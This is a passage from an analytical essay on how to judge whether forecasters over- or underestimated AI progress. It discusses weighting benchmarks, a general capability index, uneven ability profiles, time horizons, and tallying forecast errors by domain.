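| Housework | 2035 | 2040 | −5 years |

Under the "every task" rule, the forecaster predicted 2035 but the actual date was 2040, so she overestimated AI by five years. Under the "first danger" rule, she underestimated AI by four years if hacking is the only dangerous ability on the list. The average error is +1.7 years.

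Dividing tasks more finely makes the "every task" rule harder to satisfy and a rule that requires only one task easier. If ten domains each have an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all ten arrive is about 0.1%, and the chance that at least one arrives is 99.9%. The "every task" rule also has no natural stopping point, because people can always think of another task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that testing such a definition would require an "ever-expanding and ill-defined set of benchmarks". Some researchers instead count the tasks a system has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a scheme based on a minimum level of performance across tasks with one based on the number and variety of tasks mastered. A system that masters 95 tasks out of 100 and is hopeless at the rest would do well under the second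 scheme and badly under the first.

Forecasters don't apply the "every task" rule consistently either. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by 2061. Other respondents were asked a logically similar question, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answer was 122 years, or 2138. If both happen in 2090, the first group will have overestimated AI by 29 years and the second will have underestimated it by 48.

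### No answer, or an incomplete question?

People who call the overall question ill-posed might mean that there is no fact of the matter about whether people overestimated AI as a whole, however many details are added. Or they might mean, more weakly, that the question is incomplete, like asking whether a shop is far away without saying from where, and can be answered once someone supplies the missing detail.

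The best support for the strong reading is an impossibility theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that no method of combining different types of scale can satisfy a set of plausible conditions. One might infer that for many concepts with several dimensions, such as democracy or biodiversity, no case ranks above another overall. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement and of how it limits the ways dimensions can be combined. They don't defend any particular method of combining dimensions, and suspect that no single method suits every concept.

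The two-line proof also fails to support the strong reading. It shows that some weights give "underestimated" and others give "overestimated", but not that those weights are equally reasonable. Showing that would require the further premise that no purpose favours some weights over others. This premise is false, because a hospital manager who wants to know whether people overestimated AI has good reason to give radiology more weight than poker.

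The argument does support the weak reading. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion about claims of general intelligence. He defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated limits on resources such as time and computing power, so each task's probability acts as its weight. He argues that without a stated distribution and resource limits, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined".

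Majumdar also argues that tiny changes to the mix of tasks can invalidate the claim that a system is an AGI. A verdict on surprises is that fragile only when V is close to zero, as it was for the 2016 survey. Starting from equal weights, reversing the result of the 2025 survey would require shifting at least 24% of the total weight from Cybench to SWE-bench.

A verdict can be complete even if nobody has written down exact weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that philosophers often treat a comparison as having three parts: two items and the respect in which they are compared. Some argue that a comparison makes no sense without the third part, but the context often supplies it. Rough agreement about weights may also be enough. In the 2025 survey, V is positive for every set of weights in which no benchmark gets more than 39%. People who accept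 that limit can agree that the forecasters underestimated AI on those four benchmarks, even if they disagree about everything else.

### Money and danger as weights

We could weight tasks by how much money they are worth or by how dangerous they are. Either standard would give an answer, but the two answers can conflict. Suppose an economist gives software 70% of the weight because companies spend so much on it, and gives the other three benchmarks 10% each. V is −1.6 points, so people overestimated AI. A security official who gives hacking 70% and the others 10% each gets +14.6 points, so people underestimated it. Both have used the same four errors correctly. Because the economist is asking about valuable work and the official about threats, they can reach opposite verdicts and may still not disagree about anything AI did.

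Even the economist's question needs more detail, because prices change as AI improves. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on translation and the same on plumbing, and forecasters underestimate AI by 30 points at translation and overestimate it by 10 points at plumbing. Weighted by spending, they underestimate AI by an average of 10 points. If AI then makes translation 90% cheaper and people buy the same amount of it, the average becomes an overestimate of 6.4 points, because translation's share of the spending falls from 50% to 9%.

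Company revenue can't stand in for the total value of what AI can do either. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster in the 2025 survey expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of that year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, even though the same forecasters had overestimated AI's performance on the software benchmark.

Danger is also an ambiguous standard. One official might weight each ability by the harm it is likely to cause, while another watches only for the first ability that could cause a catastrophe. They would also have to agree on which catastrophe to prioritize, since a person who fears engineered viruses has little reason to give hacking 70% of the weight.

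Both standards come from what people care about. Weights might instead come from the benchmarks themselves, if their scores correlate strongly enough to suggest that they all measure much the same thing.

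## Whether a general level of ability makes the overall question answerable

Benchmark scores correlate strongly. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that one order doesn't help predict the other. The median was 0.73, and benchmarks from different fields correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79), so a model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat them at coding too.

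The best objection to the argument that the overall question needs weights is that one number may capture most of what separates strong models from weak ones. If it does, a forecaster can predict that number and later check whether her forecast was too high or too low, without deciding how much winning olympiad medals should count relative to folding shirts.

### One score from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which put GPT-6 Astra at 166, is a number of this kind. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it draws on 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of them, so Epoch borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

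expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its score on the index), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope, α, controls how sharply scores rise as C passes D. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together. If models tested on two benchmarks did much worse on the second, the second must be harder, and the capability estimate for a model tested only on the second accounts for this. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

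Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21.

| Model's capability | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a forecaster expects the best model to reach a C of 145, and it reaches 150. If she used this table to predict the benchmark scores, her predictions are 10 points too low on WeirdML and 24 points too low on ARC-AGI. A higher C raises the expected score on every benchmark, so if models follow the formula, she has underestimated AI on all 41, and therefore on average, however the benchmarks are weighted.

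The index also has a fairly steady trend to forecast. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI separately estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

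A forecast made in April 2024 that assumed the old pace would continue would have been about 14 points too low two years later. Nobody could have stated that forecast in those units, because the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, didn't come out until 2025. The paper makes simple forecasts of its own, so this kind of prediction can be scored from now on.

### How much one factor explains

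Factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, estimate how much of the variation in a large set of scores a few underlying dimensions could explain. A general factor is a single dimension that explains a large share of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half in a more varied collection of benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. In human cognitive tests, the share is usually 40% to 60%.

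Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one in 2024. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the first study and 0.73 in the second, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which need to cover most of the relevant abilities for the factors to mean much. Ten text benchmarks, for example, can't show whether skill at mathematics is correlated with skill at a physical task such as folding laundry.

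These analyses also mix old models with new ones, which makes abilities look more closely connected than they may be. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow between the ages of 4 and 16, so one factor would explain most of the variation in both, even though having bigger feet doesn't improve vocabulary. Epoch gives a similar warning about its correlations, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

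Krakauer reduces this problem by analysing each period separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm it. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated. The result is compatible with a general factor that has weakened, vanished or stayed the same. The 75% from 156 models is much better evidence that a general factor still exists.

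### Perfect correlation, uneven scores

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't make AI even. In this invented example, three successive models take three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading clocks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Second | 70% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 80% | 70% | 30% | 60% |

Any two of the tests have a correlation of exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model scores 50 points lower on clocks than on mathematics. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because calculating it involves subtracting each test's average (70%, 60% and 20%), which removes the differences between tests. Epoch's formula would similarly attribute the low clock scores to a high D for the clock benchmark, rather than to a weakness in any particular model.

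Suppose one forecaster correctly expects the third model to average 60% but assumes it will score 60% on every test. Her errors are +20, +10 and −30 points, so she is surprised in both directions despite the perfect correlation. A second forecaster looks at the first two models and expects no further progress. Her errors are +10 points on every test, so she has simply underestimated AI.

The formula shows what separates these two forecasters. A score depends on C − D, so anyone predicting it has to estimate both the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If she knows the slope, the surprise is upward whenever

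(C − her estimate of C) > (D − her estimate of D)

That is, she must have underestimated the model's capability by more than she underestimated the benchmark's difficulty. A mistake about C affects every benchmark and is part of the shared error, b, while mistakes about D differ between benchmarks and create the spread, s. A general factor helps her estimate only C. If she underestimates the best model by 5 points but believes that a clock test has a difficulty of 130 when it is really 150, she will still predict too high a score on that test.

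The index also can't place people meaningfully on the same scale. Under the formula, a test-taker with a higher C should do better on every benchmark. But at the start of 2026 people were still far better than the best model at reading clocks, while models were far better than most people at competition mathematics. No single C for people fits both results. The general factor summarises differences between models, so it doesn't capture the mismatch between models and people that makes the frontier jagged.

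### Six systems and eight abilities

Real systems resemble the invented ones, at least roughly. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (August 2026) measured the strengths and weaknesses of six systems from Google and OpenAI. They assembled 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated, from 0 to 5, how much each question demanded of each of 18 mental abilities. The researchers discarded two abilities for which the two models' ratings didn't agree and merged the other 16 into eight groups.

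The researchers estimated each system's abilities from the questions it got right and wrong. Their statistical model assumes that a system's weakest relevant ability does most to hold it back, though strengths elsewhere can help a little. These are the averages for the six systems, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better:

| Ability | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic memory (knowing facts) | 5.59 |
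| Social cognition | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (remembering events) | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning (how to use things) | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of view) | 0.29 |

All six systems had similarly shaped profiles. Averaged over the eight abilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.70, Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.38, and the other four scored between about 2.6 and 2.9. The gap between the best and worst abilities is nearly five times the gap between the best and worst systems.

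But the stronger systems hadn't improved evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning and the next-best system 2.37, while the systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language. Someone who had raised the older systems' scores by the same amount in every area would have underestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning.

The shape is less certain than it appears in the table. Prunty and colleagues warn that a high demand on one ability isn't equivalent to a high demand on another. If the questions rated 3 for object permanence are harder than those rated 3 for language, every system will look weak at object permanence, and the six profiles will look more alike than they are. The raw scores vary much less than the estimates, from 46% on questions that involve object permanence to 65% on those that involve social cognition.

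The researchers didn't test people, so the low estimates don't show that the systems are worse than people at those tasks. They used mostly text questions and included small models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, so the profiles are also a poor guide to the best AI of late 2026.

### What goes into the index

Epoch's choice of benchmarks for its index affects how much each kind of work counts. Adding ten coding benchmarks would make a model's score depend more on coding. The statistical fit also gives more influence to benchmarks that separate models clearly, whether or not anyone cares about the tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let users who disagree with Epoch's choices pick their own set. A hospital manager and a security official could then each have a general index and get different verdicts.

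Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments. A robot that only folds laundry would have no scores to include. An upward surprise on the index is therefore about the kind of model evaluated on these benchmarks, even if people describe it as a surprise about AI in general.

The index's units matter less for an overall verdict. If the best model scores higher than forecast, stretching or squeezing the scale won't change that. But the units do affect how large a surprise looks, and what a forecaster who assumes steady progress will expect.

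METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI converts horizons to logarithms because progress then follows a roughly straight line, which makes a rise from one hour to two count as much as a rise from ten to 20. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples aren't equally hard to achieve. The tasks hardly got harder for AI as their length rose from two minutes to 30, but they got steadily harder outside that range. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expected the second increase to take as long as the first would probably have been disappointed, even if AI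 kept improving at the same rate.

### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR developed its measure mainly for software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains but different horizons, and METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The three-model table shows the same pattern, with AI improving in every field while large gaps remain between fields.

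Such gaps can produce large forecast errors. Suppose horizons double every six months in two fields, but one field's horizon is always 100 times as long as the other's. The weaker field is then more than three years behind. A forecaster who knows the growth rate exactly but assumes both fields have the same horizon will be wrong by years about at least one of them.

Using a computer was once a good example of such a gap. Epoch AI notes that people completed about 73% of the original OSWorld tasks, taking a median of only 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information quickly in texts that most people would need days to read. By the end of 2025, the best AI score on OSWorld had reached 72.6%, close to the human score.

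A harder version of the test suggests that similar gaps remain. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), AI agents struggled with 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people, 57.4% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the easy ones. Tasks that were harder for people tended to be harder for the agents too, but the agents still struggled with many easy tasks because of what they had to see and click. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends in software horizons apply only partly to general computer use.

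*Think Fast* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It measures horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and finds that a model's horizon on each benchmark usually falls within a factor of ten of its overall horizon. It argues that this is close enough for a single horizon to be a meaningful summary. But if horizons double every six months, a factor of ten amounts to about 20 months of progress, which is a lot when predicting when a capability will arrive. The analysis also leaves out benchmarks where a model's score hardly changes with task length, which happens when the model is almost perfect or no better than guessing. Those benchmarks are the most likely to show where the model is unusually strong or weak.

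### Whether the gaps will fill

If AI becomes equally good at everything, forecasters will have fewer gaps to misjudge. Toner describes three ways people come to expect this. Some imagine a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a person working from home can. Others think that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. Still others assume that models mature like children, with all their abilities growing together. Toner criticises an example of this, a chart from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and extends the line to an automated AI researcher.

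Toner expects important weaknesses to persist, though she says these people might be right. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but thinks the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal. One of her examples is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop. Claude set prices and discussed orders with customers, which she considers remarkable. But it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost.

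The general factor doesn't settle this dispute, because it has two possible explanations. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But deep ability would help with a task that no developer had thought of, while in the contingent world someone would have to notice the weakness and pay to fix it.

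Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest pattern in its data, which it called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models did unusually well at using computers to carry out tasks, but not at vision or advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and that this focus didn't automatically make the models excellent at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the data included Claude models only up to Opus 4. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the weakness in mathematics is gone, but that could have happened in either world.

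Automated research could fill many gaps even if abilities are separate, because it would make each improvement easier. But it would probably help most where a program can check the answers, and less with business strategy or with robotics, which needs time for physical trials. It might therefore widen some gaps before closing them, which supports Toner's point about timing.

The jaggedness index fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, which shows that a new model can improve most where the old one was weakest. But two tests and two models from one company can't show that AI abilities are becoming more even in general.

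A smoother frontier wouldn't change past surprises either. If AI were better than people at everything by 2040, the experts surveyed in 2016 would still have predicted laundry-folding robots too early and AI that matches the best Putnam contestants too late.

### How far the overall verdict returns

The correlation between benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much a general factor could help. Suppose a forecaster's errors in ten domains had a correlation of 0.73, the median in Epoch's comparison, and she was as likely to expect too much as too little. If the shared and domain-specific parts of her error were both normally distributed, the standard deviation of the shared part would be about 1.6 times that of the domain-specific part. All ten surprises would be in the same direction about 38% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the errors were independent. She would still have surprises in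 both directions about 62% of the time.

This calculation uses a correlation between scores, but forecast errors may behave differently. The 0.73 is probably too high for this purpose because it includes models released years apart. Forecasters who judge what will be difficult for AI by what is difficult for people would add further errors that differ between domains. But forecasters who extrapolate from each benchmark's past scores already have a good estimate of its difficulty, so their errors may agree more often.

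A large enough error about general progress can still outweigh these differences. At 14 points of progress a year, someone who underestimates the index by 14 points is a year behind. AI will do worse than she expects only on a benchmark whose difficulty she has underestimated by more than a year's progress. Perhaps few established tests of text and code are that misleading, in which case "people underestimated AI" could be a fair conclusion about those tests under almost any weighting. That conclusion would not cover robots, which could still arrive years later than expected.

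## How to tally surprises domain by domain

A tally by domain would count robotics separately, so good results on text and code couldn't hide failures in robotics. But someone has to choose the domains and decide which forecasts belong in each, and a bad choice can make the tally no more useful than a single overall number.

### Abilities, skills or uses

Morris and colleagues compare three ways of dividing up what AI can do. One is by cognitive ability, using categories psychologists developed for people, such as memory and reasoning. The leading schemes have about ten to twenty main categories, few enough to take in at a glance. But these categories may leave out things only machines can do, and a model that passes a memory test may still fail at real work that needs memory.

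Practical skills, such as coding, writing or persuasion, are easier for most people to interpret, and many benchmarks already test them. But there are too many to forecast each one. The US government's O*NET database lists 232 work activities, and the European Commission's ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. A shorter list needs some principle for deciding what to leave out, and skills also change as jobs do.

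Dividing by deployed impact means grouping tasks by what people use AI for. This may suit policymakers, but the data appear only after people have started using a system, and the value of a task varies with time and place. It would also be awkward in a tally of capability, because a domain could gain or lose tasks when customers changed their habits, even if AI's abilities stayed the same.

The same benchmark can fall into different domains depending on how the domains are defined. Cybench, the hacking test, fits under cybersecurity if the domains are practical skills. It doesn't fit any single cognitive ability, because hacking takes knowledge, reasoning and working memory. If the domains are types of impact, it might count as a threat to hospitals or as a service to companies that pay people to find their weaknesses.

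Practical skills probably make the best rows for the tally, since most scored forecasts are about benchmarks and most benchmarks test skills. Cognitive abilities are more useful for explaining a surprise afterwards, and impacts for deciding how much it matters.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* shows what a detailed division by ability looks like. It adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. These are GPT-5's scores, from 2025, in two of the domains:

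| Domain | Narrower ability | GPT-5's points | Points available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speaking naturally | 2 | 3 |
| Hearing | Telling speech sounds apart | 0 | 1 |
| Hearing | Keeping a rhythm | 0 | 1 |
| Hearing | Judging music | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | Perceiving images and video | 2 | 4 |
| Vision | Generating images and video | 2 | 3 |
| Vision | Visual reasoning | 0 | 2 |
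| Vision | Scanning a complex scene | 0 | 1 |

A forecaster who expected GPT-5 to score six out of ten on hearing would have been exactly right about the domain. But if she had expected it to earn 60% of the points for each ability within hearing, she would have underestimated it at transcription and overestimated it at music.

The scheme also leaves out physical tasks such as laundry. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in the human theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure minds, not the quality of a machine's motors and sensors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has nine indicators, each with a five-level scale, and these include handling objects and robotic intelligence. But the OECD accepts that good benchmarks for the advanced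 levels often don't exist, so a forecast about those levels might be impossible to score.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly specify tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, and invite people to grade AI systems themselves. This protects the scheme from outdated benchmarks, but it makes tallying surprises harder, because two people could grade the same system differently and disagree about whether a forecast was too high.

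### Whether errors within a domain agree

Giving mathematics its own row is useful only if forecasters tend to make similar errors on different mathematical tasks. Statisticians can measure this by splitting the variance of the errors into two parts:

total variance = variance between domains + variance within domains

If every domain has the same number of tasks, the between-domain variance is the variance of the domains' average errors, and the within-domain variance is the average of the domains' error variances.

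Suppose forecasters make these six errors, in percentage points:

| Task | Forecast error | Domain by skill | Domain by customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping with algebra homework | +12 | Mathematics | Households |
| Helping with geometry homework | +8 | Mathematics | Households |
| Doing a shop's accounts | +10 | Mathematics | Shops |
| Folding clothes at home | −12 | Handling objects | Households |
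| Packing customers' bags | −10 | Handling objects | Shops |
| Stacking shelves | −8 | Handling objects | Shops |

The errors average zero and their total variance is 102.7. Grouping the tasks by skill gives two domains with average errors of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100 between domains and 2.7 within them. About 97% of the variation is therefore between domains. Grouping the tasks by customer gives averages of +2.7 and −2.7, which reduces the variance between domains to 7.1 and its share of the total to 7%. Knowing only that forecasters slightly underestimated AI "for households" would therefore be almost no help in estimating the error on any task in that row.

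The share of variance between domains needs a baseline, because it tends to rise with the number of domains. Assigning N tasks to k domains at random would give an average share of (k − 1) / (N − 1). For six tasks, that is 20% with two domains, 60% with four, and 100% with six, because each task is then its own domain.

Forecast errors share a direction more consistently in some groups of tasks than in others. In the 2016 expert survey, errors on games mostly ran in one direction, while those on language and coding mostly ran in the other. The three robotics tasks looked even more consistent in 2023, but robots have since started outrunning people sooner than forecast, and they had already missed the forecast date for laundry.

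### When to stop dividing

Splitting robotics into running and handling objects still groups different tasks together, since handling a plate differs from handling a shirt, and a silk shirt may behave differently from a cotton one. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind met the same problem while designing Humanity's First Exam. They started with five broad areas of failure and a pilot set of 500 prompts, found that a single prompt often mixed several skills, and separated the areas into 23 single skills. Even within a single skill, models could pass one prompt and fail a close variation of it.

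Since there is always a finer division, a tally needs a stopping rule. A sensible one is to split a domain only if doing so would improve predictions of the forecast error on the next task. Suppose a domain has n scored tasks, half in each of two possible subdomains. Let v be the variance of the errors inside each subdomain, and g the true gap between the subdomains' average errors. If we predict the next error from the average for the whole domain, our expected squared mistake is:

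v + g²/4 + v/n

The middle term is there because each subdomain's average is g/2 away from the average for the domain. The last is there because an average of n errors is itself uncertain. With a separate average for each subdomain, the middle term disappears, but each average now comes from only n/2 tasks:

v + 2v/n

Splitting therefore helps only if g²/4 is greater than v/n. We can't observe the true gap g, only an estimate of it, and chance makes the square of that estimate larger, g² + 4v/n on average. The observed gap should therefore be greater than √(8v/n) to justify splitting.

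If errors typically fall 10 points from their subdomain's average (v = 100), a domain with eight tasks needs an observed gap of more than 10 points to justify a split, while a gap of 5 points is enough with 32 tasks. Each split halves the number of tasks, so the next gap has to be about 1.4 times as large unless the errors have become more alike. The splitting therefore soon stops. Three robot tasks are too few to apply the rule. Running and handling objects can be separate domains for new forecasts, but the old results that suggested the split shouldn't count as evidence for it.

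Prunty and colleagues offer another way to decide how broad each domain should be. They merged abilities that questions tended to require together (a correlation of roughly 0.5 or more). These groupings depend on the questions, not on how well any AI system answers them, so whoever draws the boundaries can't adjust them to suit the results.

### One entry from start to finish

The 2025 AI Digest survey is a good example of a complete entry. The numbers come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the AI Futures Project explains how the organisers combined the answers.

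| Part of the entry | Cybench |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast | 62%, the median of the respondents' own median forecasts |
| Date of forecast | Late November 2024 to January 2025 |
| Date due | End of 2025 |
| Task | Professional hacking-contest problems, solved from start to finish without guidance on the intermediate steps |
| Score when forecast | 35% |
| Outcome | 82% |
| Sign | Upward |
| Size | +20 points |
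| Domain | Cybersecurity |
| Doubts | One of the 40 problems missing from the result; some forecasters expected companies to withhold high scores |

Recording the starting score also makes it possible to measure a surprise by comparing the actual gain with the expected one. Forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and AI gained 47, or 1.7 times as much. The forecast date matters too, because the starting score can change during a survey. The announcement of o3 partway through this one raised the starting score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. AI made 78% of the expected gain if measured from the earlier score, but only 56% if measured from the later one. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, so a separate entry for each group would be better than a single entry.

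An entry should also name the system that produced the outcome. The survey's forecast for RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, almost matched the recorded outcome. Epoch AI notes that this outcome came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. It adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have scored higher, so the upward surprise may be larger than the small error suggests.

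### What the finished table reports

A finished table has to distinguish domains where forecasters were right from domains where nobody made a forecast. These five rows come from a table based only on that survey. A benchmark result counts as close if it is within five points of the forecast, and a yes-or-no result counts as close if forecasters thought it more likely than not.

| Domain | Scored forecasts | Upward | Close | Downward | Unscorable forecasts |
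| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Software engineering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 0 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Visual perception | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Handling objects | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from "medium" to "high", but OpenAI then removed the category, so the forecast can't be scored. Deleting the persuasion row would hide that people had tried to predict this ability and nobody could check the answer. The empty rows for vision and handling objects are also useful, because forecasters can use them to see where new questions would add most.

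A longer table should give the average and spread of the errors in each domain, in the units of the original tests. It should also report each group of forecasters separately. Otherwise a row of downward surprises might appear only because unusually optimistic people made most of its forecasts.

### Too few forecasts

The most serious practical problem with a tally by domain is scarce data. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provided only four scored questions about what AI could do. The AI Digest survey had one benchmark for each kind of work, so it can't show whether errors within a domain run in the same direction. The AI Futures Project also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, but that is a second forecast of the same benchmark, so it isn't evidence about other software work.

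Rows with few forecasts are also easy to misread. If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, four independent errors would all have the same sign one time in eight. In a table of ten domains with four forecasts each, there would be a 74% chance that at least one domain would look consistently overestimated or underestimated just by luck.

One remedy is to pull each domain's average towards the average for all domains, and to pull hardest where there are fewest forecasts. Let B be the true variance between domains, W the variance within them and n the number of forecasts in a domain:

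estimate = overall average + [B / (B + W/n)] × (domain average − overall average)

Cybench's error was +20 points, and the average across the survey's four percentage benchmarks was +6.6. We can't estimate B or W from this survey, but if we assume they are equal, Cybench's result moves the cybersecurity estimate halfway from the average to +20, which is +13.3. If four cybersecurity benchmarks had averaged +20, the estimate would be +17.3. The overall average is therefore a reasonable starting guess for a domain with little data, even for someone who wants a separate verdict on each domain.

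Drawing domain boundaries after the results are known creates another problem, which more data won't fix. Anyone who can see the errors can put every upward surprise in one domain and every downward surprise in another, then give both domains plausible names. The best protection is to publish the list of domains with the forecasts, including a rule for tasks that could belong to two of them.

### Tasks that need several abilities

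Suppose a task has three parts, all of which must succeed, and a forecaster gives AI an independent 80% chance of success on each. She expects it to complete the whole task 51% of the time. AI turns out to manage the first two parts every time and the third only 45% of the time. She underestimated it by 20 points on each of the first two parts and overestimated it by 35 on the third, which averages to an underestimate of 1.7 points. But AI completes the whole task only 45% of the time, so she overestimated it by 6 points. A tally of the parts would get the direction of her error wrong for the whole task, which is the job somebody wants done.

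Not every task works like this. A person with a poor memory for appointments can often get by with careful planning, whereas excellent spatial reasoning won't help someone who has never learned to operate a car. Prunty and colleagues use one formula to cover both extremes and the cases between them. For each ability a task needs, they take the margin m, which is the system's ability minus the task's demand. They then combine the K margins:

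z = −(1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

When τ is close to zero, z is the average margin, so strengths make up for weaknesses. As τ grows, z approaches the lowest margin. The usual S-shaped curve converts z to a chance of success, with z = 0 meaning 50%. For a task with margins of +2, +2 and −2, averaging gives 66%, the lowest margin alone gives 12%, and τ = 1 gives 28%.

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because it best recovered the profiles of simulated systems with known abilities. They haven't shown that real tasks follow it. AI developers also work around weak abilities. *A Definition of AGI* describes how they partly make up for models' lack of long-term memory by giving models enormous amounts of text to read at once, though this is expensive and doesn't scale to weeks of work.

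Nobody knows the right rule for most jobs, so it is safer to forecast whole jobs directly and give them their own rows. For example, planning a child's birthday party would go under organising events, and a surprise in that job wouldn't count again under writing or arithmetic.

### When someone needs one verdict

A ministry may have one budget for responding to AI and need to decide whether to spend it sooner. A table with a dozen rows doesn't settle that decision, so its staff will combine the rows somehow, if only in their heads. They would do better to write down the purpose, the weights and the rule for combining errors, ideally before they see the results.

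Weights can come from the people who do the work. Prunty and colleagues asked workers to rank the five activities that mattered most in their jobs, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Checking things had an average importance score of 1.44 and took 10.2 hours a week, while using a computer scored 0.96 and took 15.7 hours. If forecasters overestimated AI by 10 points at checking and underestimated it by 10 points at computer use, weighting by importance would give a combined error of −2 points, an overestimate, but weighting by hours would give +2.1, an underestimate. Describing a tally only as "weighted by how people work" would therefore be too vague.

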